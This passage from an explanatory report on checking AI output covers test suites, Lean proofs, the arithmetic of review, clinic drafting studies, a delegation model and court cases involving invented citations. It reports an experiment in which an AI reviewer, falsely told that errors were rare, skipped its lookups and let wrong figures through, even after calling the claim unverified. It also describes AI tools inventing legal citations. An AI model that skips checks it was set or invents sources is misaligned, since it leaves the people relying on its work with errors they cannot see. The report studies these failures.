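The method assumes the expert is always right. Test questions come with an answer key, but the clinic has only its nurses, who miss some errors. Whenever a nurse approves a wrong draft, the system treats it as correct and learns nothing from the error. Errors at the clinic are also rare, so the thresholds would adjust slowly. The 5% target counts all errors equally, so the few that get through could be the most dangerous ones. The clinic could send every message that mentions a fever straight to a nurse, whatever its score.

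### Tests and proofs

A computer can check some kinds of output without relying on whether they look right. For code, the usual method is a test, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. Running a test takes few resources and gives the same outcome every time, but passing shows only that the program works on those inputs.

Tests also become less dependable as models improve. Iyengar used a larger set of tests to identify wrong programs, then measured how many of them had passed a well-known smaller set. The smaller set missed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, but 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. A weak model's faulty program tends to fail at once, whereas a strong model's may fail only in an unusual case that the tests leave out. It is therefore worth measuring again how many errors the tests miss after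 switching to a better model.

A proof can cover every case. Lean, introduced in 2013, is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and their proofs so that a computer can check them. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, the notes to an MIT lecture, describe its design as a small trusted core, called the kernel, that checks proofs from untrusted sources. The process has three steps:

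1. Someone writes the statement to be proved in Lean's language, where every term has an exact definition.
2. A person or a model writes a proof, which Lean breaks down into elementary logical steps.
3. The kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the basic assumptions and the earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. If a single step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

Suppose a long proof replaces a − (b − c) with a − b − c. The correct result is a − b + c. For example, 10 − (5 − 2) is 7, but the mistaken version gives 3. A tired reader could easily miss the wrong sign in a page of algebra. The proof checker Lean would reject the step because no rule allows it. Its kernel checks only the logic, so elegant prose around the mistake would make no difference.

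Lean's check also does not depend on who wrote the proof. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics. No researcher can personally check every result, so mathematicians have had to rely on each other's care. Lean helps remove this bottleneck by letting them build on work by people they have never met. They can build on a model's work in the same way. In the talk *Lean* (2026), the language's creator, de Moura, gives the example of Alexeev and Mixon, who solved a problem with a $1,000 prize and used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof. Other programs can also check an exported proof, which guards against a fault in Lean itself.

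The method works for software too. In another 2026 talk, also called *Lean*, de Moura describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean. The new version passed its tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input.

Mathematics written in ordinary prose has no such protection. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. According to the report, one had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

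A complete Lean proof of the original claim could not have contained that sign error. Lean would also have protected the two dependent papers, because it does not accept a result as proved until everything the result relies on is proved. Three withdrawals out of 722 is only 0.4%, but that counts only the errors found within a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more.

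### What a proof checker cannot tell

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, someone might ask a model to prove that all even prime numbers greater than 2 have some remarkable property. No such numbers exist, so none can lack the property, and Lean will accept a very short proof that is valid but worthless.

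Small differences in definitions can have the same effect. In Lean's natural numbers, which include no negative numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a person who writes a formula with ordinary subtraction in mind may end up with a proof of something else. Lean cannot check whether a statement means what its writer intended, so someone who understands the subject has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. That is usually far less work than reading the proof, which may be thousands of times longer. Lean also cannot check whether a result is new or important.

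The proof about the compression program has the same limit. It holds for every input, but only under the written definition of "correct". If that definition left out a requirement, such as a cap on memory use, the proof would not show that the program meets it.

The clinic's dose check is a much simpler case of the same problem. A program can confirm that the draft and the prescription record give the same dose. If the doctor changed the dose by phone yesterday and nobody updated the record, the draft will pass the check and still be wrong.

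### Making output easier to check

Output is easiest to check when it can be compared with something outside the model. With the same model and instructions, Claude Code caught 91% of the errors in numbers, which it could recalculate, but only 27% of the errors in citations, whose sources it never opened.

A source helps reviewers most if they can see the relevant passage straight away. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that links to sources encourage people to check more critically, but warns that the sources may be invented. A deployer can avoid this by having its software copy the passage from the original document and show it beside the claim, since a model that supplies the quotation may invent that too.

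Some output can be tested instead. A reviewer who needs the total of a column of figures can ask the model for a spreadsheet formula rather than a number, then change an entry and see whether the total updates correctly. A similar test would have exposed the refund defect in the programming experiment in seconds.

Checking is easiest when the output quickly gives a visible result and any error would show in it. Anyone can see that a web page has overlapping text or that a map puts Manchester in the sea. But a chart with wrong figures can look as good as a correct one, so a neat appearance is no reason to trust the numbers.

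The clinic could also make omissions visible by listing on the screen each symptom the patient mentioned, next to the sentence in the reply that dealt with it. If the reply ignored a fever, the space beside "fever" would be blank. The list would have to come from the patient's own words, because a model that overlooked the fever when writing the reply could also leave it off the list.

Some questions still can't be checked against anything, such as whether this patient's sore throat and fever call for a blood test today. The nurse has to answer those herself, but she no longer has to search a well-written letter to find them.

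## When is checking worth its cost?

Even a good check takes time. A nurse at the clinic who checks the model's drafts could spend that time writing replies herself. The clinic therefore has to decide both whether to check the drafts and whether to use the model at all. Checking the drafts can be better than sending them unchecked and still leave the clinic worse off than if it didn't use the model.

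### The arithmetic of review

Checking pays when

error rate × catch rate × harm per error > checking cost

The left side is the average harm that checking one draft prevents. Both sides are in minutes here, so the clinic has to decide how many minutes of staff time it would give up to prevent one error. Using the model pays when

time saved + harm from the errors people make unaided > checking cost + harm from missed errors

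In an invented example, a draft saves a nurse 5 minutes of writing and takes her 3 minutes to check. Of every 1,000 drafts, 30 are wrong, and nurses catch a third of those, about the same share as the doctors caught in Biro's experiment. Each error they miss does 400 minutes of harm on average. Checking a draft therefore prevents an average of 0.03 × 1/3 × 400 = 4 minutes of harm for 3 minutes of work, so it is worth doing.

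| Minutes per 1,000 drafts | Unchecked | One third caught | Two thirds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing time saved | +5,000 | +5,000 | +5,000 |
| Checking | 0 | −3,000 | −3,000 |
| Harm from missed errors | −12,000 | −8,000 | −4,000 |
| **Net, if handwritten replies contain no errors** | −7,000 | −6,000 | −2,000 |
| **Net, if handwritten replies contain 18 errors** | +200 | +1,200 | +5,200 |

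Checking improves the result by 1,000 minutes, but the clinic still loses 6,000 minutes if its nurses would have made no errors writing the replies themselves. Nurses do make errors, and if they would have made 18 equally harmful ones in 1,000 replies, those errors would have caused 7,200 minutes of harm, so the clinic gains 1,200 minutes by using the model. The break-even point is 15 errors per 1,000 replies, so a clinic that has never audited its nurses' own replies can't tell whether it is gaining or losing.

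Catching two thirds of the errors instead of one third is worth another 4,000 minutes with no change to the model. Even then, the clinic loses 2,000 minutes if handwritten replies contain no errors. It would have to catch more than 83% of the model's errors to break even in that case.

These sums rest on several assumptions:

- *Caught errors cost nothing to fix.* Rewriting ten drafts at 8 minutes each would take only 80 minutes. But if the nurses also spent a minute polishing each of the 970 correct drafts, they would use up most of the 1,200 minutes gained.
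- *Nurses never discard a correct draft.* Discarding 5% of them would lose about 240 minutes of saved writing.
- *Nurses catch serious errors as often as mild ones.* If the ten errors they caught would have done only 200 minutes of harm each, checking would prevent 2,000 minutes of harm at a cost of 3,000, and it would no longer pay.
- *Every draft is equally likely to be wrong.* If 200 drafts about medicines contained 21 of the 30 errors, checking only those would take 600 minutes and prevent 2,800 minutes of harm. Checking the other 800 would take 2,400 minutes and prevent only 1,200.

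These calculations also combine the patient's harm with the clinic's time, but a nurse who skips a check saves three minutes of her own time and seldom bears the harm, counted here as 400.

Harm per error is usually the hardest of these figures to estimate. In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Solomon Lijo suggests calculating how harmful an error would have to be to change the decision:

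break-even harm per error = time saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

Suppose again that handwritten replies contain 18 errors per 1,000 and the nurses catch a third of the model's. Checked drafts save 2 minutes each and let through 20 errors, two more than handwriting, so they are better than handwriting if an error does less than 2/0.002 = 1,000 minutes of harm. Checking itself pays only if an error does more than 300 minutes of harm. This gives the clinic three options:

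| Harm per error | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 300 minutes | Use the drafts unchecked |
| 300 to 1,000 minutes | Use the drafts and check them |
| More than 1,000 minutes | Write the replies by hand |

A clinic can still choose between checked drafts and handwriting if it doesn't know whether to count an error as 400 lost minutes or 800. If its nurses caught two thirds of the errors, checked drafts would be both quicker and more accurate, so they would be the better choice however harmful an error was.

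### How long should a check take?

A nurse who reads for longer than three minutes will catch more errors, but each extra minute is likely to find fewer. Lijo treats checking as a search, using mathematics that the US Navy's researchers developed in the 1940s for finding targets. Let q be the share of drafts that are wrong, and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. After V minutes of checking each draft, the share that still contain an undiscovered error is

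q × e^(−V/κ)

In each further minute, the reviewer finds roughly 1/κ of the errors that remain. Finding one saves c − R minutes, where c is the harm it would have done and R is the time it takes to repair. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average, so the reviewer should stop when the share of drafts with an undiscovered error has fallen to

κ / (c − R)

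In Lijo's example, checking for an error takes 5 minutes, repairing one takes 10 minutes, and dealing with one that gets through takes 600 minutes. Checking stops being worthwhile when the probability of an error falls below 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

| Drafts that are wrong | Best checking time per draft | Drafts still wrong after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
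| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

A reviewer may check each draft until the chance of a remaining error is low enough to accept. That threshold does not depend on how many drafts were wrong to begin with, so a better model makes this reviewer's work faster but no more accurate, until the model is good enough to use without checking.

Under the same model, the nurses in the 1,000-draft example would gain little by checking for longer. If three minutes of reading per draft catches a third of errors, κ is about 7.4 minutes. For errors that do 400 minutes of harm and take no time to fix, the best checking time is then about 3.6 minutes per draft, which reduces the loss only from 6,000 minutes to 5,977. Making errors twice as quick to find, perhaps by showing the prescription beside the draft, would reduce the loss to about 3,050 minutes.

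Lijo also calculates the effect of trusting a model too much. In his example, a reviewer who underestimates the model's error rate by a factor of ten saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall, after counting the harm from missed errors. A reviewer who overestimates the rate by a factor of ten loses only 7 minutes, so anyone who is unsure of a model's error rate does better to guess high.

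The mathematics assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters and that the reviewer raises no false alarms. It also assumes that more time always improves the chance of finding the error, which is doubtful for omissions.

### A test with an AI reviewer

To see how a real reviewer would weigh checking time against missed errors, Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs written by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies, and he had changed one figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error lost 600, so checking all nine lines took 27 minutes. If a full check catches every error, it saves time on average when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contain an error.

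The reviewer's behaviour changed close to that point. When Lijo told it that 2% of briefs were wrong, it checked no lines in three quarters of the briefs. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of briefs, and at 10% and above it checked every line in every brief. In 96% of these reviews, it checked either none of the nine lines or all of them.

That policy was not quite the best, because a brief look at the likeliest place can be worth more than a thorough check when errors are fairly rare. In a separate test with 25 faulty briefs, a single lookup caught the error in 32% of them because the reviewer was good at choosing a suspicious line. At an error rate of 5%, one lookup would prevent 0.05 × 0.32 × 600 = 9.6 minutes of harm for 3 minutes of checking, a gain of 6.6 minutes. A full check would prevent 30 minutes of harm for 27 minutes of checking, a gain of only 3 minutes.

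Lijo then falsely told the reviewer that 3% of briefs were wrong, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine briefs (22.5%) went out with a wrong figure. None had when it was given the correct error rate. Using the time values in the instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of harm. In another version, Lijo warned it to treat claims about the writer's track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified but still checked nothing.

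Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so all the harm came from not looking. This suggests that an organisation using an AI reviewer should be very careful about what it tells the reviewer about error rates. The test is weak evidence about nurses, whose instructions don't state how much an error matters and who can look at a wrong figure without noticing it. It also used only one reviewing model, and the errors were planted.

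Checking can also be wasted effort. Haiku made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer nothing about the error rate, it checked every line of 20 briefs and found nothing to correct. Using the two models together cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long.

### How much time do drafts save on patients' messages?

The invented clinic's saving of 5 minutes of writing per draft is generous compared with the measured saving. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes the study of 75 health professionals who used 19.4% of the AI drafts they saw. The times come from the health record system's logs, which covered more than 55,000 patient messages between October 2023 and August 2024. Replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 seconds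 for replies from scratch, a saving of 24 seconds, or about 7%.

The saving is only 24 seconds per reply, or 400 minutes over 1,000 replies. One extra missed error per 1,000 replies would cancel it, because each missed error does 400 minutes of harm in the invented example. The real saving could also be smaller, because staff chose when to use a draft and may have done so mostly for simple messages that were quick to answer anyway.

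Staff used 194 of every 1,000 drafts, which saved them roughly 78 minutes. If they spent just six seconds glancing at each of the other 806, they lost about 81 minutes, more than they saved. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that the system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that never got a reply. The hospital could avoid some of this waste by drafting replies only to messages likely to need an answer.

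A Dartmouth College study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), examined how much editing the drafts need. Its main results are based on 400 messages, for which the researchers paid clinicians to write ideal replies. News reports in July 2026 described it as covering 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, but about 144,000 of those were training material. A language model compared each AI draft with the clinician's reply and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete to turn the draft into that reply, but the researchers did not time anyone.

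The best general-purpose model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced drafts that contained 43% of what the clinician wanted to say, but because the drafts were long, only 20% of their content was worth keeping. Seegmiller and colleagues combined the two figures into a score of 26%, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. When they used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was 24%. Clinicians disagree so much about what to write that even a colleague's reply would need heavy editing.

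The score is a rough guide to time. It counts deleting a sentence as the same amount of work as writing one, although deleting takes a second, so it probably understates the benefit of a draft. But it also leaves out the time the clinician spends reading the draft and deciding what to change.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* says doctors may spend longer editing an AI draft than writing a reply themselves, but it leaves measuring the editing time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, thinks editing could take longer than writing if a doctor has to change 75% of a message. He guesses that drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if that share fell below 30%. His colleagues tell him drafts already save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

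Some edits also require medical judgement. One draft for a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea suggested that she might need to change her diet because of her acid reflux medicine. The doctor deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. Seegmiller and colleagues found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions did so in 2%.

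Studies at other hospitals also found that drafts saved little or no time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 of them. In one, by Tai-Seale and colleagues, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, compared with doctors still waiting for access, took just as long to reply and sent longer replies. In another, a pilot at Stanford, staff used 20% of the drafts, and the time they spent reading and writing did not change.

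The Stanford staff nevertheless reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, the report on the pilot, suggests that editing may be less tiring than writing. If that keeps nurses from leaving their jobs, the clinic benefits even if they save no time. But a nurse who finds the work easier may also be reading less carefully, and the pilot's time measurements can't distinguish easier work from less careful reading.

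### Does checking cancel the gains?

In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (November 2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, argued that the time and effort people spend on checking often offset the gains from AI. She calls this the *verification burden*. A checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or when to stop looking, whereas a writer usually knows when a piece of work is finished. Finding an error starts another round of correction and checking. Feigh says the research does not establish a universal "tax" on productivity.

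*AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) reported her argument without that caution. The full headline says errors are erasing any productivity gains, and the article concludes that AI is "much more trouble than it's worth".

The best-known evidence for this view comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In early 2025, it studied 16 experienced software developers working on 246 tasks, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. This is good evidence that people can misjudge the time they save, but it does not show that checking caused the delay. Lijo reanalysed the data and found them consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

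The result is also out of date. METR (2026) thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026, but calls its later data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. It had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

Other randomised studies that included some checking have found clear gains. Stewart, Anise and colleagues gave 50 product designers and 50 product managers three tasks, such as adding an item to an app's menu, in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026). Half of each group could use Figma Make, which produces designs from written requests. A moderator stopped the clock only after confirming that the design matched a picture of the target, so the times include correcting any visible mistakes.

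Among participants who finished the tasks, those with the tool took about 20% less time. Most of the saving came from the product managers, and the designers' overall saving was not statistically significant. The researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool, although an outside company recruited the participants and ran the sessions. Leaving out people who did not finish could also have affected the comparison. The result still contradicts the claim that checking always cancels out the time saved, but comparing a design with a picture is one of the easiest kinds of checking, and an office worker checking a report has no correct version to compare it with.

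The longer checking takes compared with doing the work, the less time a model can save. Lijo illustrates this with GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. An expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt, and GPT-5 produced an attempt in about 4.5 minutes. If an expert reviews every attempt, the whole process can be at most 404/(4.5 + 109), or about 3.6, times as fast as an expert working alone, even if every attempt is perfect. OpenAI's announcement described leading models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, without counting review. Allowing for review and for attempts that the expert has to redo, OpenAI's researchers estimated that the process was 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast as an expert working alone.

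A model's draft can save much less time when the reply to a patient is short. The clinicians' replies in the Dartmouth data averaged about 50 to 70 words, which take a minute or two to type. If the New York replies were of similar length, most of the six minutes they took was spent reading the message, looking at the record and deciding what to say. A careful nurse also has to do all of that to check a draft.

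Time savings can also come with more errors. Lijo cites an experiment in which researchers gave consultants a task that they expected the older GPT-4 model to handle badly. Consultants working without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% reached the right answer. Those given GPT-4 and a short introduction to it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes and made 0.245 more errors per task, so using the model saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. On a task better suited to the model, consultants with GPT-4 were 25% faster and produced better work, so measuring time alone would not have shown which task the model handled badly.

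Surveys suggest that checking uses up much, but not all, of the time AI saves. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) covers 6,000 workers in the US, the UK and Australia. According to Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, they also spent 6.4 hours a week on tasks such as giving the AI background information and correcting its answers, including 2.2 hours supervising its output. If this work has not already been subtracted from the 11 hours, the net saving is 4.6 hours. Glean sells AI software to companies, and METR's developers show how unreliable workers' own estimates can be.

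*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) gives much lower figures. Its survey found time savings on 140 of 156 work tasks, but the average across all of them was only 1.9%. Data analysis was among the highest, at 11.8%. A few tasks took longer with AI, including handling customers' complaints, which is somewhat like answering worried patients.

Saving time on individual tasks may not speed up the organisation either. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workplace where AI writes drafts quickly, people review them, and errors the reviewers miss come back later as extra work. If the reviewers are already busy, a little more work can cause long delays. For example, if a nurse can check 20 drafts an hour and 16 arrive, a simple queueing formula gives an average of 15 minutes for each draft to get through, including the wait. If faster drafting and returned errors raise the number to 19, the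 average becomes an hour, so patients wait longer even though each reply takes less work than before.

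## Who gains, who checks and who pays when an error gets through?

In the clinic's 1,000-draft example, a three-minute check prevented four minutes of harm on average, but most of that harm would have fallen on the patient, not the nurse. If a twentieth of the harm comes back to her as complaints and extra work, each check takes her 3 minutes and saves her 0.2 minutes. She may therefore skip it even if she knows exactly how often the model is wrong.

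### A model of the worker's choice

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this conflict mathematically. A worker decides whether to use an AI and how carefully to check its work. She does whatever is best for her, and her employer, which judges her by results, has to live with the consequences. The model has four steps:

1. *Delegation.* The worker gives the AI a share d of her tasks, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and does the rest by hand. She gets a task right with probability p_w, and the AI gets it right with probability p_a.
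2. *Checking effort.* She checks the AI's work with effort s, from 0 (none) to 1 (the most she can do).
3. *Detection.* Her catch rate, φ, depends on her effort and on her checking skill, α. In the paper's main example φ = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), so each extra bit of effort finds fewer errors than the last. When she catches an error, she redoes the task by hand, with her usual chance of getting it right.
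4. *Payoffs.* The worker and the employer each gain from a success, lose from a failure and bear some of the cost of her effort, but in different amounts.

The chance that a task succeeds is

(1 − d)p_w + d[p_a + (1 − p_a)φp_w]

The paper's default values give the employer more to gain and lose than the worker, and make it feel only 30% of her effort.

| | Worker | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a success | 8 | 14 |
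| Loss from a failure | 6 | 12 |
| Share of the worker's effort cost that counts | 100% | 30% |

The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Using the AI doesn't reduce the worker's payoff, while checking with full effort reduces it by 1. If doing the task by hand reduces it by 2.5, her payoff from working by hand is 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2, and the employer's is 0.75 × 14 − 0.25 × 12 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75. If she hands over everything and checks nothing, she gets 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 and the employer gets 0.65 × 14 − 0.35 × 12 = 4.9. Handing over the task unchecked therefore raises her payoff by 1.1 and lowers the employer's by 1.85.

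Whether she checks depends on how good she is at it. Catching all of the AI's errors would be worth 2.8 to her, after subtracting the work of redoing those tasks. A weak checker (α = 0.15) catches only 23% of errors at full effort, so she gains 0.65 but gives up 1 in effort. Checking less doesn't help, because even the first and most productive bit of effort returns only 0.84 per unit. She therefore sends the AI's work out unchecked. The employer would want her to check, because it would gain 1.5 from the same effort and lose 0.3.

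A strong checker, with α = 1, does best with 68% of full effort, which catches 58% of errors.

| What the worker does | Tasks that succeed | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| Uses the AI unchecked (the weak checker's choice) | 65% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Weak checker, full effort | 71% | 2.75 | 6.11 |
| Strong checker, her own choice of effort | 80% | 4.03 | 8.48 |
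| Strong checker, full effort | 82.5% | 3.97 | 8.98 |

When the strong checker uses the AI, she and the employer both gain, although it is less accurate than she is. Even she stops checking sooner than the employer would like. Full effort would leave her less than 0.1 worse off and the employer about 0.5 better off. The employer gains more when the weak checker works by hand than when she uses the AI, even if she checks its output as hard as she can.

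### Why behaviour can change suddenly

A worker in this model delegates either all of her tasks or none, because the tasks are alike and if she gains by delegating one, she gains more by delegating them all. The weak checker switches when the burden of doing a task by hand reaches 1.4. Just below that level, she does everything herself and the employer's payoff is about 7.1. Just above it, she delegates everything unchecked, the success rate drops from 75% to 65%, and the employer's payoff falls to 4.9. A slightly busier month could be enough to make her switch, and the employer would see no warning in her error rate beforehand.

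Improving the AI can cause the same switch from working by hand to delegating. Suppose a weak checker's cost of working by hand is only 1. When the AI is right 65% of the time, she works by hand and the employer's payoff is 7.2. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating becomes slightly better for her, so she switches and the employer's payoff falls to 6.2. For an employer whose weak checkers were already delegating, the same improvement would raise the payoff from 4.9 to 6.2.

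When a worker gets better at checking, the employer's payoff can also fall at first. If doing the task by hand costs 1.25, a worker with a checking skill of 0.24 does it herself, but at 0.26 she finds it just worthwhile to delegate to the AI and check its output. She still misses more than three quarters of the AI's errors, and the employer's payoff falls from about 7.1 to 6.3. The payoff recovers only when she becomes considerably better at checking.

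Real people probably change their habits less sharply than workers in the original model. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty that grows faster the more a worker delegates, some workers delegated only part of their work, and delegation changed gradually instead of jumping. Some delegation still helped the worker and hurt the employer.

### What an employer can do about it

Huang and colleagues test several remedies, and most of them help some workers and not others.

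Training a worker to check better was usually a cheaper way to bring her up to the employer's standard than training her to do the task faster. This assumes that a unit of checking skill costs as much to teach as a unit of speed, which nobody has measured. In the example above, the weak checker's skill would have to rise from 0.15 to about 0.37 before the employer got as much from her with the AI as without it. That may be hard to achieve, since the doctors in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of training and still followed a good deal of wrong advice.

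**A bonus for success.** The employer can give the worker 1 unit of its own gain from each success. For the weak checker in the example, checking would still leave her worse off, so she carries on as before and the employer's payoff drops from 4.9 to 4.25. Other workers do start to check. In a further test, the employer chose the best bonus for each worker and the gains were more widespread, but part of the improvement came from the researchers' assumption that bonuses also benefit the employer by improving motivation.

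An employer that can observe how much a worker checks can pay for checking directly. A payment of 0.2 per unit of effort reduced the number of situations in which the AI made the employer worse off. It has little effect on the weak checker, who starts to check with 8% of full effort and raises the employer's payoff to about 5. Outside the model, extra checks often find nothing, as in the programming experiment, so an employer that paid by the minute could end up paying for a lot of useless checking.

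Huang and colleagues chose illustrative numbers that make these effects visible. The model leaves out false rejections. It shows that a sensible worker can do damage without any automation bias, but not how often this happens.

The paper's only real data come from one clinician in a study of chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician agreed with the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of 38 cases, and the AI did so in 36.8%. With the AI's output, the clinician agreed on all 14 in 39.5% and took about a third less time. This looks like the trade-off in the paper's model, with time saved and accuracy lost, but the difference between 44.7% and 39.5% is only two cases. According to the fitted model, this clinician would also have preferred to work without the AI, so the exercise shows how to apply the model but is not evidence that doctors delegate too much.

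### Invented citations in court

Court decisions show more clearly who bears the consequences of an error, because judges write down what went wrong. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Charlotin, lists decisions in which a party relied on false material from an AI, usually citations of cases that do not exist. It held 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, it held 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them American.

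The database counts decisions, not penalties, and some of those decisions are only warnings. It leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. Some of the rise may come from judges and lawyers checking citations more closely.

People without a lawyer account for 885 of the American decisions and lawyers for 587. The conflict in Huang's model hardly applies to the larger group, because people who represent themselves both save the time and stand to lose the case. In 2023, for example, a court in Maine dismissed one such person's complaint and ordered them to pay legal costs. Incentives can't be the main reason for these errors. A more likely reason is that people without legal training don't know how to check a citation. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, adds that they often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer, so their alternative may be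 a badly argued case or no case at all.

A lawyer saves time, but the case belongs to the client. American decisions involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, then reached 361 in 2026 by early October.

One of the harshest outcomes came in a New York trademark dispute, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. Judge Failla writes that Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief in June 2025 in which 14 of about 60 cited cases did not exist. He had given up a legal research subscription because of its cost and sometimes used a law library's databases instead, but he told the judge that he "didn't have the time" to go there for this brief. He ran the brief through AI tools three times and never checked the citations himself.

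Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant in the same case, found the errors within two days. He sent Feldman a list of at least 13 invented cases and eight real ones with quotations that did not appear in them. Feldman asked him to check a corrected draft before Feldman filed it. MacMull refused, and then told the judge. Feldman then filed two more documents with false citations while the judge was deciding what to do about the original brief.

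Feldman's client, Affable, suffered the heaviest loss. In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against it, so it lost the case without a decision on the merits of its defence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable would now have to seek a remedy by suing Feldman for malpractice, which would mean paying for another lawsuit. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the judge also told the plaintiffs' lawyers to apply for their fees, which Feldman would have to pay. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that, in what appears to be the same case, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI.

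Huang's model fits Feldman's first brief fairly well, because checking had become expensive for him and he would lose nothing if nobody noticed the errors. The lawyers fined $5,000 in 2023 for citing invented cases in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca also blamed a limited research subscription. The model fits Feldman's later filings badly, because he still didn't check his citations when a judge was reading every one and checking was clearly in his interest.

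Lack of money for research may be a factor in other cases too. Stanford CIS reports an analysis of 114 American cases involving lawyers, in which 90% of the firms were solo practices or small firms. The figure does not prove that small firms make more of these errors, because such firms are common and the analysis covers only lawyers who were caught. But a solo lawyer has no colleague to read the brief and may be less able to afford a good database.

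The output of expensive tools also needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI research products for lawyers produced false material 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up documents before answering.

### Do penalties make checking worthwhile?

In Huang's model, fining a worker for an error she could have caught raises her loss from a failure. The weak checker in the example, whose loss is 6, would start to check once her loss passed about 8. She would go back to working without the AI only if her loss reached about 25, roughly double the employer's own loss.

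How much a penalty deters a lawyer depends on what she expects to pay, which is usually far less than the sums in the headlines. Vaquill found a payment of more than $1 in only 158 of the 587 American decisions involving lawyers. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, and these sums mix fines with the other side's legal fees. If a lawyer thought she had a one in ten chance of being caught citing an invented case and having to pay $3,000, her expected cost would be $300, which is less than many lawyers charge for an hour. The damage to her reputation could easily be a stronger deterrent.

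Judges also punish lawyers for how they respond after someone finds the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more open. Leniency for admitting an error quickly weakens the incentive to check beforehand, but it encourages lawyers to correct the error before a judge relies on it.

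Courts do not always hold the employer responsible. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware decision of 13 November 2026, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the judge spared the firm and ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. The lawyer had learned that quotations in his brief were false, but he removed the quotation marks and left the false account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Making the lawyer pay gives him a reason to check, but it could also leave a firm content with having a policy while its deadlines make careful checking impractical.

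### Consultants' reports

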